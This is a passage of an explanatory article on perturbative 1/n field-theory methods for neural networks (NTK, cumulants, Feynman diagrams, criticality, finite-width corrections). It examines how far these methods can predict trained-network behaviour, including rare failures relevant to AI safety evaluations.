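# Can perturbative field theory predict what trained neural networks learn well enough to matter for safety?

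## What is being predicted, and the background needed to judge it

Perturbative field theory is a family of methods that physicists developed for systems with very many interacting parts. They start from an idealised case without interactions, which can be solved exactly, and add corrections in powers of a small number. Theorists have recently applied these methods to artificial neural networks, the trainable functions behind modern AI systems. The idealised case is then a network with infinitely many neurons in each layer, and the small number is one divided by the actual number of neurons per layer. Theorists often keep track of the correction terms with pictures called Feynman diagrams. The question is how much of what a trained network learns these calculations can predict, and whether that is enough to matter for safety.

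Predicting what networks learn matters for safety because anyone who decides to release a model must judge how it will act on inputs that nobody has tried. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that an evaluation typically contains hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. A failure that occurs once in a million queries will almost certainly be missing from the test and almost certainly occur in deployment. To forecast such failures, they estimate the probability of a harmful answer to each test query and extrapolate the largest of these probabilities to bigger samples. When they forecast the risk at 90,000 queries from only 900, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. This method is a respectable benchmark and needs no theory of learning, but it assumes that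 the queries in deployment come from the same distribution as the queries in the test.

A theory that worked from the training set-up or the weights might predict more. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) count rigorous foundations for safety work among the aims of such a theory, but they say the theory now emerging mostly describes coarse aggregate statistics. Safety cases tend to depend on specific details, so the theory would need to describe more than these statistics to support them.

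### Networks, width and depth

The calculations mostly concern the fully connected network. Its input x is a list of numbers. Each neuron in the first hidden layer computes a weighted sum of those numbers and applies a fixed nonlinear function φ to the sum. φ is often the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each neuron in the next layer does the same with the previous layer's outputs, and a last weighted sum gives the network's output f(x). The width n is the number of neurons in a hidden layer, and the depth L is the number of layers.

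Before training, the software draws every weight at random, usually from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with mean zero. Training then uses gradient descent, which repeatedly computes the error on the training examples and shifts each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. The learning rate sets the size of the shift. Two random draws give different functions before training and, in general, after it.

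### Why a very wide random network is Gaussian

Take a network with one hidden layer and write its output as

f(x) = (1/√n) Σᵢ vᵢ φ(hᵢ(x)),

where hᵢ(x) is the weighted sum inside neuron i, and the output weights vᵢ are independent draws with mean zero and variance one. For a fixed x this is a sum of n independent random terms with the same distribution, divided by √n. The central limit theorem applies, and as n grows the distribution of f(x) over random draws approaches a Gaussian. The same argument works for several inputs at once, since the list of outputs f(x₁), f(x₂), … is a sum of n independent random lists. A random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian is a Gaussian process. Halverson (2026), in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, traces the result to work by Neal in the 1990s.

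A Gaussian process with mean zero has only one thing left to specify, the covariance between its values at two inputs:

K(x, x′) = E[φ(h(x)) φ(h(x′))],

where E denotes the average over random weights. K is an example of a kernel, a function that measures how similar a network treats two inputs as being. For deeper networks the argument repeats layer by layer. If the sums entering one layer are Gaussian with a known kernel, the sums entering the next are again Gaussian, with a kernel that follows from the previous one by a formula of the same type. Bahri, Hanin and colleagues (2023), in *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width*, give the recursion and extend it to convolutional networks, where the number of channels plays the part of the width.

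### Why the kernel then stays frozen

Training needs a second kernel. If the steps are small and the error is the squared difference between the output and the correct answer y, the chain rule gives, up to a constant,

df(x)/dt = −Σₐ (f(xₐ) − yₐ) Θ(x, xₐ),

with the sum running over training examples a. Each example moves the output at x in proportion to its own remaining error and to Θ(x, xₐ). Θ is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK. To compute it, take the gradient of the output with respect to all the weights at x, take it again at x′, and form the inner product of the two.

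The equation holds at any width, but it is usually not useful because Θ depends on the weights, which change during training. It becomes useful under the NTK parameterisation, in which the weights start at order one and every sum over n neurons carries an explicit factor of 1/√n, as in the formula for f above. Θ is then an average of contributions from n neurons, so by the law of large numbers nearly every random draw of the initial weights gives the same Θ once n is large.

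In the limit, Θ also keeps its initial value throughout training. The gradient that reaches each hidden neuron carries a factor of 1/√n, so the neuron's value changes by only order 1/√n over the whole of training. Because Θ averages over these neurons, its change vanishes as n grows. The output can still fit the data because it sums n of these changes, each multiplied by another 1/√n, and so changes by order n × 1/√n × 1/√n = 1.

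When Θ is constant, the equation is linear and can be solved exactly. After long training, the network's prediction at a new input is its initial output there plus a weighted sum of its initial errors on the training examples, with weights that depend only on Θ. This is kernel regression, an old statistical method, except that the architecture determines the kernel, which a statistician would normally choose. The result holds for squared error and learning rates below a critical value, as Bahri and colleagues explain.

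It is remarkable mathematics, but it has an obvious defect as a model of deep learning, because nothing that happens inside the network during training affects the outcome. Halverson tells students they should complain about this.

### Feature learning, and two ways to scale the output

The infinitely wide network just described lacks feature learning, which is change in a network's internal representations during training, as opposed to a reweighting of features that were there from the start. Researchers disagree about the full definition, but Simon and colleagues offer a minimum that everyone accepts. The hidden activations on a given input must move away from their initial values, and in the infinitely wide network they do not. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (Roberts and Yaida, 2021) treats this lack of feature learning as the main reason to calculate the first correction in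 1/n.

But infinite width alone does not stop features from moving. The mean-field parameterisation gives the output layer a factor of 1/n instead of 1/√n and raises the learning rate in proportion to n. The larger learning rate cancels the factor of 1/n in the gradient reaching each neuron, so the neuron moves by an amount of order one however wide the network is. The output adds n such movements, each multiplied by 1/n, so it also changes by order one. The drawback is that the output starts close to zero, at a size of order 1/√n. The form of this parameterisation for deep networks is called muP, short for maximal update parameterisation.

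Theorists call training lazy when the kernel hardly changes and rich when it changes substantially. Both regimes also occur at ordinary widths. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment by Chizat and others in which a network of 200 hidden neurons learns to imitate a "teacher" network with three. The two runs differ only in a constant that multiplies the output. With the constant at 30, the error falls while the weights hardly move. At 0.1, the weights grow and cluster around the three directions that the teacher uses. Researchers disagree about which parameterisation better describes large models in practice. The answer matters because an expansion around a frozen kernel works only if the kernel changes little.

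### What field theory has to do with it

Halverson defines a field theory as an ensemble of functions together with a way to compute their correlators, which are averages of products such as f(x₁)f(x₂)f(x₃)f(x₄). A random network fits this definition. The network is the function f, and the ensemble is the set of all networks that the random draw could produce.

In a free theory, one without interactions, the distribution is Gaussian, and the averages of single values and of products of two values determine every other average. An infinitely wide network is a free theory in this sense. Cumulants measure how a network of finite width departs from it. A cumulant is what remains of a higher-order average after subtracting the part determined by lower-order averages, and for a Gaussian, all cumulants beyond the second are zero. For a network with one hidden layer of width n, the fourth cumulant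 is proportional to 1/n, the sixth to 1/n², and so on. Physicists interpret a nonzero fourth cumulant as a sign of interaction, so a wide but finite network corresponds to a weakly interacting theory.

That ordering makes a perturbative expansion possible. Any quantity of interest takes the form A₀ + A₁/n + A₂/n² + …, where A₀ is the infinite-width value and A₁/n is the first-order correction. Most calculations stop there. In deep networks the corrections build up from layer to layer, and Roberts and Yaida argue that the ratio that matters is L/n, depth over width.

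The randomness in a neural network is the ordinary kind produced by a random number generator, and none of this assumes anything quantum. In Halverson's account, a set of correlators may or may not be quantum, and showing that it is requires several further conditions.

### Four targets, from easiest to hardest

A claim that theory "predicts neural networks" can refer to four different targets: statistics over random networks, how the kernel changes during training, the particular features one network learns, and that network's behaviour on unfamiliar or rare inputs.

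Statistics over random networks require only the distribution of the initial weights. The simplest example is a network without biases or the nonlinear function φ. For a Gaussian variable with mean zero, the average fourth power is three times the square of the variance. Bahri and colleagues show that after l hidden layers of width n, the true average is larger than this by a factor of (1 + 2/n)^l, which to first order is 1 + 2l/n. With ten layers of width 1,000, the excess is 2% and the first-order estimate is almost exact. With fifty layers of width 100, the true factor is about 2.7 and the first-order estimate is 2. Readers can check this on a laptop by sampling random networks and measuring the average.

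To predict how the kernel changes in training, a theory also needs the data and the learning rule as inputs. One well-documented change is alignment. On the training set, the NTK is a matrix whose leading eigenvectors are the patterns the network fits fastest. During training, these eigenvectors tend to turn towards the correct answers. *A Theory of Neural Tangent Kernel Alignment and Its Influence on Training* (Shan and Bordelon, 2021) calls this effect prominent and ubiquitous. In experiments reported in *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025), larger learning rates produced stronger alignment across several architectures. *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners* (2021) cites a finding by Fort and colleagues that the kernel can shift rapidly at the start of training, after which kernel regression with the altered kernel describes the network well. A theory would have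 to predict the size and direction of this shift in advance.

A kernel is still a summary over all neurons, and different sets of neurons can share one. Predicting the particular features that one network learns therefore requires specifying what its neurons end up computing. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a network with 512 hidden neurons to add numbers modulo 23, as on a clock with 23 hours. After training, the weights of each neuron trace a cosine wave with one of eleven possible frequencies. The frequency depends on the neuron's random initial weights, because one that starts out large, with its input and output waves well aligned, outgrows the others. Multiplying every number by a constant modulo 23 can turn any frequency into any other and leaves the task unchanged, so over random starts each neuron has a one-in-eleven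 chance of each frequency. This average is correct, but it can't be used to predict which frequency a particular neuron will learn in a given network.

Behaviour on unfamiliar or rare inputs is the hardest to predict, because the training data constrain it only weakly. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech recognition model six times, changing only the random seed. On held-out recordings of the kind used in training, the runs' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, another speech dataset, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the seed that did best on the familiar recordings did worst. All six runs began from identical weights. The seed changed the order of the data and which neurons were randomly switched off during training, a technique called dropout. Even a perfect theory of random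 initial weights therefore could not have predicted these differences.

### An average over networks and an average for one network

The frequencies of the clock-arithmetic network point to a distinction between two kinds of average that matters for much of what follows. A theorist can fix the input and average over random weights, which physicists call an annealed average, or fix the weights and average over inputs, which gives a quenched average. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) study the quenched kind in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They warn against confusing the two and note that the annealed kind is common elsewhere in deep learning theory.

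Averaging over networks and averaging over inputs can give quite different results. The output of an untrained ReLU network, averaged over random draws of the weights, is zero for every input, because each output weight is as likely to be positive as negative. If we instead take one given network and average its output over inputs, the result is generally not zero, and calculating it requires knowing that network's weights.

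Some quantities are self-averaging, meaning that their value in one large random network is close to the average over all such networks. *The edge of chaos* (2021) links this condition to the central limit theorem and to small fluctuations around the mean. Kernels of wide networks are self-averaging because they are averages over many neurons. The output of a network in the NTK parameterisation is not self-averaging, since it still varies between random initialisations even at infinite width.

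*Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023) reports that, in the mean-field setting, the predictions and kernels of networks of finite width n vary between initialisations with a variance of order 1/n, while their averages differ from the infinite-width values by an amount also of order 1/n. A variance of order 1/n means a typical deviation of order 1/√n. At a width of 1,024, ignoring constants, a single network therefore deviates from the average by about 3%, while the first-order correction to that average is about 0.1%. An experimenter who trains a thousand networks may well detect this correction, but in any one network the random variation obscures it. The expansion can also supply the variance, which a developer can use to estimate how far a model is likely to deviate from the average, but not in which direction.

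Networks trained from different seeds also differ more on some inputs than on others. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-word probabilities of language models trained from different seeds. The models came to agree on frequent tokens (words or pieces of words) sooner and more reliably than on infrequent ones. Only the larger models converged again late in training after diverging earlier. An average over networks therefore approximates a single model better on common inputs than on rare ones, and the failures that evaluations miss are rare by definition.

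## Untrained networks: deriving the corrections and checking them against simulation

Statistics over random networks are the easiest of the four targets. If the 1/n expansion failed on them, there would be little point in applying it to trained networks.

### Why a finite layer is not quite Gaussian

The weighted sum inside a neuron, before the nonlinear function φ acts on it, is the neuron's preactivation. Leaving out biases, the preactivations in one layer depend on those in the previous layer through

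hᵢ(next) = (1/√n) Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ φ(hⱼ),

where the weights Wᵢⱼ are independent Gaussian draws with mean zero and variance C. Suppose the previous layer is held fixed. Each new preactivation is then a sum of Gaussian weights multiplied by fixed numbers, so it is exactly Gaussian at any width, with variance

G = (C/n) Σⱼ φ(hⱼ)².

Banta, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Structures of Neural Network Effective Theories*, build their calculation on this fact. The departure from a Gaussian comes from G itself, which depends on the earlier weights and so differs from one random network to the next. All neurons in a layer share the same G. In a network where G happens to be large, they all tend to have large preactivations, of either sign. Two neurons in the same layer are therefore uncorrelated but not independent:

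E[h₁²h₂²] − E[h₁²]E[h₂²] = E[G²] − E[G]² = Var(G).

The fourth cumulant of a single neuron's preactivation is three times the variance of the random kernel G. Since G is an average over n neurons, its variance is of order 1/n, and theorists write it as V/n. V is the four-point cumulant of the preactivations. For four different inputs, it gives the covariance between two entries of the kernel, G(x₁, x₂) and G(x₃, x₄).

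V changes from layer to layer, for two reasons. The first is sampling noise. Even if the previous layer were exactly Gaussian with variance K, an average over only n neurons would still fluctuate. The second is inheritance, because the previous layer's variance was itself a little too large or too small, and some of that error carries over. For a single input and layers of equal width, this gives

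Vₗ₊₁ = C²(⟨φ⁴⟩ − ⟨φ²⟩²) + χ² Vₗ.

The angle brackets denote an average over a Gaussian preactivation with variance Kₗ, the infinite-width kernel at layer l, which follows the recursion Kₗ₊₁ = C⟨φ²⟩. The derivative of Kₗ₊₁ with respect to Kₗ is χ, which measures how much of a small error in the variance survives one layer. V is zero in the first layer because the inputs are fixed, and the recursion then gives V at any depth. Banta and colleagues give the recursion for four different inputs, along with new results for cumulants of six and eight preactivations. Physicists compare the procedure to a renormalisation group flow, which describes how the description of a system changes from one scale to the next. Wu and colleagues also compute cumulants layer by layer, but for a single fixed network, averaging over its inputs.

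### A deep linear network, with numbers

The simplest case is the network without φ, for which Bahri and colleagues give the factor (1 + 2/n)^L. The derivation sets C = 1 and tracks the squared length of the activation vector divided by n. Each layer multiplies this quantity by the average of n squared standard Gaussians. The multiplier has mean 1 and variance 2/n, so its second moment is 1 + 2/n. Multipliers in different layers are independent, so the second moment of the tracked quantity grows by a factor of 1 + 2/n per layer. The recursion for V reproduces the first-order part, 1 + 2L/n, because in a linear network ⟨φ⁴⟩ − ⟨φ²⟩² = 2K² and χ = 1, so V grows by 2K² per layer.

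| Width n | Layers L | L/n | Exact factor | First order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 1.219 | 1.20 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 | 1.221 | 1.20 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 7.24 | 3.00 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 7.37 | 3.00 |

The error of the first-order estimate depends on the ratio of depth to width, L/n, because the exact factor is close to e^(2L/n). Increasing the width tenfold therefore doesn't improve the accuracy if the depth also increases tenfold. The estimate is less than 2% too low at a ratio of 0.1 and more than 50% too low at a ratio of 1.

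Adding higher orders improves the estimate slowly. For 100 layers of width 100, the estimates at first, second, third, fourth and fifth order are 3.00, 4.98, 6.27, 6.90 and 7.14. Five orders would therefore give a good estimate here, but in networks with a nonlinear φ, even the second order is laborious to calculate.

The constant in front of L/n also matters. For a ReLU network with C = 2, the same recursion shows that V grows by 5K² per layer instead of 2K². With a single input, the exact factor is (1 + 5/n)^L. At width 100, this factor is 1.63 for ten layers, compared with a first-order estimate of 1.50, and about 130 for a hundred layers, compared with an estimate of 6. A depth-to-width ratio small enough for the first-order estimate to be accurate in linear networks can be too large in others.

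This example also shows that an average can describe a single network poorly. The mean squared length is 1 at every depth and width. But the logarithm of each layer's multiplier has a mean of about −1/n and a variance of about 2/n, and both add up over the layers. When L equals n, the median network has a squared length of about 0.37, and a few networks with very large values keep the mean at 1.

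### What a Feynman diagram stands for

Feynman diagrams are shorthand for terms in an expansion around a Gaussian, both in particle physics and here, though here the lines don't represent moving particles. Dyer and Gur-Ari (2019) used them in *Asymptotics of Wide Networks from Feynman Diagrams* to find the power of n with which a given average scales.

Their method is easiest to see in a linear network with one hidden layer, f(x) = (1/√n) Σᵢ vᵢuᵢ, where uᵢ is the preactivation of neuron i and the input has length one. The average of f⁴ involves four copies of f, each contributing one v and one u. Isserlis' theorem states that the average of a product of Gaussian variables with mean zero is a sum over all ways of grouping them in pairs. The four v's can pair up in three ways and so can the four u's, which makes nine combinations. Each combination can be drawn as a diagram, with a dot for each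 copy of f, one type of line for each pair of v's, and another type for each pair of u's. Every dot has one line of each type, so the lines form closed loops.

Each dot contributes a factor of 1/√n. Each loop contributes a factor of n, because the neuron indices along it must all be equal and can take any of n values. In three of the nine combinations, the v's and the u's pair up in the same way, so the diagram splits into two separate loops and contributes n²/n² = 1. In the other six, a single loop runs through all four dots and contributes n/n² = 1/n. The average of f⁴ is therefore 3 + 6/n, or 3(1 + 2/n), which matches the factor for one layer from the previous calculation. The connected diagrams add up to 6/n, which is the fourth cumulant.

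Dyer and Gur-Ari extended the counting to deeper networks and to averages that contain derivatives of f, such as the mean NTK. They proved the extension for linear networks, for ReLU networks when all the inputs are equal, and for networks with one hidden layer and a smooth φ. It remained a conjecture for deep networks with a general φ, and they tested it on networks with three hidden layers and widths from 128 to 8,192, averaging over 1,000 random draws at each width. For one average that should shrink as n⁻¹, the fitted exponents were −0.98 for linear, −1.03 for ReLU and −1.01 for tanh networks. The conjecture sets only an upper limit, however, and another average with the same limit of n⁻¹ shrank as n⁻² in linear and ReLU networks.

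This method's main weakness is that it gives the power of n but not the coefficient. It can establish that a correction is of order 1/n, but not whether it is 0.1/n or 50/n, so it cannot predict the size of the correction for any actual network.

### From powers of n to actual values

Banta and colleagues showed how to calculate the coefficients from diagrams, but only for preactivations. A theory of training also needs the statistics of the NTK, and *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams* (Guillen, Misof and Gerken, 2026) provides rules for calculating these.

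One of the quantities they calculate, the tensor F, makes a good example. In a hidden layer the NTK has an entry for each pair of neurons. Θᵢⱼ(x₃, x₄) is the inner product of the gradient of neuron i's preactivation at x₃ and the gradient of neuron j's at x₄. For two different neurons this entry averages to zero. But the average of the product

hᵢ(x₁) hⱼ(x₂) Θᵢⱼ(x₃, x₄)

is not zero, because the weights that carry the signal forward into neurons i and j also appear in their gradients. This average is F/n to leading order. It measures one way in which the values in a network and its NTK are linked, a link that disappears at infinite width.

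The rules assign a meaning and a power of n to every piece of a diagram:

| Piece | Meaning | Power of n |
|---|---|---|
| Solid external line | A preactivation in the average | 1 |
| Two dotted external lines | The deviation of an NTK entry from its mean | 1 |
| Cubic vertex | Two external lines merge into one internal line, which belongs to a neuron in the previous layer | 1/n |
| Propagator, drawn as a white blob | A Gaussian average over everything attached to it, all at the same neuron | 1 |
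| Internal quartic vertex | A four-line cumulant of the previous layer, such as V or F | 1/n |
| Free neuron index | A sum over the neurons of the previous layer | n |

The diagrams for F start with four external lines, solid for x₁ and x₂ and dotted for x₃ and x₄. Lines that belong to the same neuron must meet, so x₁ joins x₃ at one cubic vertex and x₂ joins x₄ at another. Only one type of vertex can merge a solid line with a dotted one, so both vertices are of that type. The internal line leaving the first vertex carries the product φ₁φ′₃, where φ₁ means φ(h(x₁)) and φ′₃ is the derivative of φ at h(x₃), and the line leaving the second carries φ₂φ′₄.

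If the two internal lines belong to the same neuron of the previous layer, a single propagator connects them. This gives the Gaussian average ⟨φ₁φ₂φ′₃φ′₄⟩ multiplied by the previous layer's NTK between x₃ and x₄. The two vertices contribute a factor of 1/n² and the sum over the neuron index contributes n, so the term scales as 1/n.

If the lines belong to different neurons, no propagator can connect them directly. Each line gets its own propagator, and the previous layer's F links the two. There are now two vertices, two free neuron indices and one quartic vertex, which give n²/n² × 1/n = 1/n again. Every other diagram is either of higher order in 1/n or forbidden by the rules, so these two are the complete answer. When all four inputs are the same, their sum becomes

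Fₗ₊₁ = C²⟨φ²φ′²⟩ Θₗ + χ² Fₗ.

This recursion has the same form as the one for V, in that each layer adds a new contribution and multiplies the inherited one by the same χ². In a linear network with C = 1, the NTK after l layers is lK, and the recursion gives F = K²L(L − 1)/2 after L layers. Dividing the correction F/n by the product of the two kernels, K and LK, gives (L − 1)/(2n), so the depth-to-width ratio also controls this link between preactivations and the NTK.

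At order 1/n, five such tensors and the corrections to the two mean kernels determine all the joint statistics of the preactivations and the NTK. Computing the correction to the mean NTK takes five diagrams, and Guillen and colleagues believe they are the first to derive its recursion. A theory of training also requires six more tensors, which describe how the NTK changes when the weights move.

The rules reproduce the recursions that Roberts and Yaida derived through long algebra, so at this order their main benefit is less work and fewer mistakes. Guillen and colleagues state as a theorem that the rules extend to all orders once higher vertices are added, but when discussing limitations they write only that they expect this and found no contradiction in tests at order 1/n².

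### Criticality

The examples so far had χ = 1 because C had the right value. In a ReLU network the infinite-width recursion is Kₗ₊₁ = (C/2)Kₗ, so the size of the signal stays constant only if C = 2. With C = 2.2 it grows by a factor of 1.1 per layer and reaches about 117 times its initial value after 50 layers. With C = 1.8 it shrinks to about half a percent of its initial value over the same depth. Gradients explode or vanish in the same way, which makes a deep network very difficult to train. Neither happens at the critical value of C, and theorists call a network with that value critical. The standard initialisation for ReLU networks uses C = 2.

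Banta and colleagues distinguish two main classes of activation function. Scale-invariant functions, such as ReLU, keep the kernel constant at criticality. For others, such as tanh, the kernel approaches zero as a power of the depth, slowly enough for signals to pass through many layers.

A developer trains one network, not the average of many, so the fluctuations between networks must stay under control as well as the average. There are infinitely many cumulants and only the variances of the weights and biases to adjust, but Banta and colleagues found that a single condition is enough to control all the cumulants. For one input, the recursions above show why. Each layer multiplies the inherited part of V by χ² and the inherited part of a cumulant of 2k preactivations by χᵏ. These factors all build up exponentially if χ is 1.1, but none do if χ is 1.

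Guillen and colleagues extended the result to every cumulant that involves the NTK, and so to the gradients. They tested it on ReLU networks of width 200 with up to 30 layers, averaging over 1,000 random draws. The mean NTK grew in proportion to depth when C = 2, as the theory predicts. It grew exponentially when C was larger and shrank exponentially when C was smaller.

Without criticality, the corrections can grow exponentially with depth, and L/n no longer measures their size. The corrections can still be large in a critical network, as they were in the linear network whose median squared length fell to 0.37.

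### Checks against sampled networks

Roberts and Yaida checked their formulas numerically but left the plots out of their book, because they thought readers would learn little from two overlapping curves and could easily test the formulas themselves. The simpler formulas may be easy to test, but the full set of recursions for several inputs is harder, because it contains Gaussian integrals in up to four dimensions that have no closed form for most choices of φ.

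Guillen and colleagues wrote software that solves these recursions numerically and, as far as they know, were the first to do so for more than one input. They compared the results with sampled networks that use GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU. At the fourth layer, they averaged the preactivation kernel between two different inputs over a million random networks, and the NTK over 100,000. Infinite-width theory was visibly wrong for narrow networks, but adding the first-order correction brought it into close agreement with simulation at widths above about 20.

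A width of 20 is very small for an expansion in 1/n, but the networks were also shallow. In the linear example, three hidden layers of width 20 give an exact factor of 1.331 and a first-order estimate of 1.30, so we should expect good agreement at this depth. The result confirms that the formulas are right, but it doesn't show that a width of 20 would be enough for a network with fifty layers.

Guillen and colleagues prove that for ReLU and other scale-invariant activation functions, the mean NTK of an input with itself has no finite-width correction at any order, and their second test checks this. The preactivation kernel has the same property. Fluctuations in one layer's variance shift the next layer's average variance only if the relationship between the two variances is curved, and for ReLU it is a straight line. In five million random ReLU networks with four layers, the mean NTK of an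 input with itself matched its infinite-width value at every width they tried. The mean NTK for two different inputs approached its infinite-width value only as the width grew, and GeLU networks showed corrections in both cases.

This exact result applies only to the mean over random networks. The NTK of any one finite ReLU network still deviates from that mean, and these deviations are much larger than a correction of order 1/n. Measuring such a correction to within 10% would therefore require about 100n networks, ignoring constants.

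All of these tests concern the first of the four targets, statistics over random networks. The evidence here is about as good as evidence in deep learning theory gets, because the formulas follow from the definition of the network and simulations confirm them in detail. But none of these networks were trained, so the theory could pass all of these tests and still fail completely on the other three targets.

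The tests also cover only fully connected networks. Guillen and colleagues see no conceptual obstacle to other architectures, although each would need modified rules. Large language models are not fully connected, so we would need separate evidence to decide whether L/n is even the right ratio for them.

### Networks that reuse their weights

Architecture can change more than the constants. A recurrent network applies the same weight matrix at every step of a sequence, while an ordinary deep network has a different matrix for each layer. At infinite width, the averages considered here are the same for both. Seleznova (2026), in *How Long Does Infinite Width Last?*, studied how long this remains true at finite width and solved the problem exactly for linear recurrences with complex Gaussian weights.

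The quantity of interest is the average squared length of the network's state after t steps, divided by n, which infinite-width theory predicts will stay at 1. Seleznova expanded the average into pairs of weights, as in the diagrams above, and reduced the sum to a known problem about counting cycles in random permutations. When t is much smaller than √n, the prediction of 1 holds. When t = c√n and n is large, the average is instead

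(2/c²) sinh(c²/2).

This function is very flat at first and then rises steeply. At width 1,024 (√n = 32), the average is about 4% too high after 32 steps, about 80% too high after 64, and about ten times too high after 96. An ordinary linear network of the same width with 96 layers has no error in this average, and the second moment of its squared length grows by only about 21%. The two differ because a random matrix stretches some directions more than others, and reusing the matrix amplifies those directions, while a fresh matrix at each layer scrambles them.

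The accuracy for a recurrence therefore depends on t²/n, not t/n. Several recent models for long sequences use linear recurrences, and their sequences can easily be longer than the square root of their width. Standard initialisation schemes rely on the infinite-width prediction, and Seleznova concludes that they become unstable at this length.

Simulations with 100,000 samples matched the formula. The squared lengths were larger with real weights than with complex ones, in line with a lower bound that Seleznova proves. They grew even faster in recurrent networks with ReLU than in linear ones, but stayed close to 1 in ordinary networks with the same activation. There is no theory yet for the nonlinear case. As elsewhere in this section, the weights are random and untrained, and practitioners often initialize their models from other distributions.

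How wide a network must be for the expansion to work therefore depends on its architecture. For a recurrence of width 1,024, the L/n rule from fully connected networks predicts that the expansion will start to fail after roughly a thousand steps, but it starts to fail after a few dozen.

### Training only the last layer

Random-feature models train only the output layer, usually by ridge regression, which fits the data while penalising large weights. The hidden layers keep their random initial weights, so the features never change and this is still a problem about random networks. But it also yields a prediction of how well the network performs, which the kernels alone do not provide.

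Kim (2026), in *Loop Corrections in Random Feature Models*, calculated the first correction to the training and test errors. The case of one training example with correct answer y shows the idea. If K is the kernel of that example with itself in a particular random network, the training error is

γ²y²/(K + γ)²,

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. K varies between networks around a mean K̄. Because the error is a curved function of K, its average is not the error at the average kernel. To first order it is larger by a factor of

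1 + 3 Var(K)/(K̄ + γ)².

Var(K) is of order 1/n, so this correction is too. The same argument holds for many training examples, with matrices in place of numbers. The correction depends on K̄ and γ as well as width. If both are small, the denominator is small and even slight fluctuations have a large effect.

Kim tested the correction with 32 training examples, one-dimensional inputs, three simple target functions and widths from 256 to 2,048, drawing 6,000 random networks for each setting. With γ = 0.1, the correction removed the leading error in all 126 comparisons. Even on a cautious reading of the statistical uncertainty, it reduced the error at least tenfold, and typically about seventyfold. With weak penalties, the first-order formula could lose accuracy. The size of the kernel fluctuations relative to the mean kernel plus γ predicted where this happened. Its rank correlation with the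 remaining error was 0.82 for the training error and 0.95 for the test error.

The agreement is impressive, but Kim took the mean and variance of the kernel from the sampled networks instead of deriving them from the layer recursions, so the experiment tests only the step from kernel statistics to errors. Guillen and colleagues test the kernel statistics. Together, the two sets of results make a good case for the whole chain from layer recursions to errors, though nobody has yet run it from beginning to end on one problem.

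Kim evaluated the test error on one population of inputs like the training data and two less familiar ones, one with a shifted mean and one with twice the spread, keeping the training data and the random networks the same. A correction that used only the fluctuations of the kernel on the training examples moved the prediction away from the simulated error for all three populations. The full correction, which also includes fluctuations of the kernel between training and test inputs, agreed with the simulations. Kim also proves that no formula based on the training examples alone can work in general, since two models can have identical kernels on the training data and different ones elsewhere.

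Performance on shifted inputs was therefore predictable in this model, but only because Kim knew the population of test inputs and could sample the kernel on it. The prediction was also for the average error over many random networks. The correction shifts the centre of the distribution of errors but does not estimate its width, so a developer cannot use it to predict how far one particular network's error will be from that average.

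## Derivations for trained networks: how features change at first order

Training did not change the kernel in the random-feature models that Kim studied. When gradient descent adjusts every layer of a finite network, the kernel changes together with the output, so a theory has to predict both. Several groups have derived these changes to first order in 1/n for fully connected networks in the NTK parameterisation.

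### An endless chain of equations

Write R_α = f(x_α) − y_α for the remaining error on training example α. With very small training steps, the output at any input x changes at the rate

df(x)/dt = −Σ_α Θ(x, x_α) R_α.

Θ changes with the weights, and the chain rule gives its rate of change:

dΘ(x₁, x₂)/dt = −Σ_α O₃(x₁, x₂, x_α) R_α.

O₃ is the inner product of the weight gradients of Θ(x₁, x₂) and f(x_α). It contains second derivatives of the output and measures how much a training step on x_α changes the similarity between x₁ and x₂. But O₃ also depends on the weights, so its rate of change involves another function, O₄, whose rate of change involves O₅, and so on. Each function takes one more input than the last. The same problem arises in the theory of gases, where the equation for single particles involves pairs, and the equation for pairs involves triples.

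Dyer and Gur-Ari derived this chain in 2019, and Huang and Yau analysed it at about the same time under the name neural tangent hierarchy. A finite calculation has to truncate the chain, and large width justifies doing so. At the start of training, O₃ and O₄ are of order 1/n, while O₅ and O₆ are of order 1/n². To first order, O₄ therefore keeps its initial value, and the equations can be solved in reverse order, first for O₃ over time, then for Θ, then for the output. Each step can use the errors R_α from the infinite-width solution, because the functions they multiply are already of order 1/n. Those errors decay exponentially, so all the integrals are elementary.

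With a single training example, the result for the final kernel is short:

Θ_final = Θ₀ − O₃R₀/Θ₀ + O₄R₀²/(2Θ₀²),

where every quantity on the right has its value at the start of training. With many examples, the same expression becomes a sum over the eigenvectors of the initial NTK. Bahri and colleagues point out that the derivation hardly depends on the architecture or the dataset. It does require small steps and a training error that falls quickly enough for the neglected terms to stay small. Near the end of training the network behaves as if it had been using the altered kernel, with the remaining error decaying at the rates that this kernel sets.

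The starting values of O₃ and O₄ vary with the random initialization. A researcher could in principle measure them in one network and predict how its kernel will change, or average them over random initializations and predict the change for a typical network. Most theoretical work uses the averages, because they can be calculated from the architecture alone.

Dyer and Gur-Ari checked the scaling on two classes of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They trained networks of various widths for 1,024 steps on 1,000 images per class and averaged over 100 random initialisations. The mean change in an entry of the NTK was proportional to 1/n, whereas earlier theory had guaranteed only 1/√n. They also compared the predicted course of training with that of individual networks, using ten images per class. The results support the formula, but twenty images is a very small training set.

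### The dNTK and the ddNTKs

In practice, gradient descent takes steps of finite size. Roberts and Yaida therefore expand each update in powers of the learning rate, which splits O₃ and O₄ into simpler pieces.

The piece they call the differential of the NTK, or dNTK, combines the second derivatives of the output at one input with the gradients at two others:

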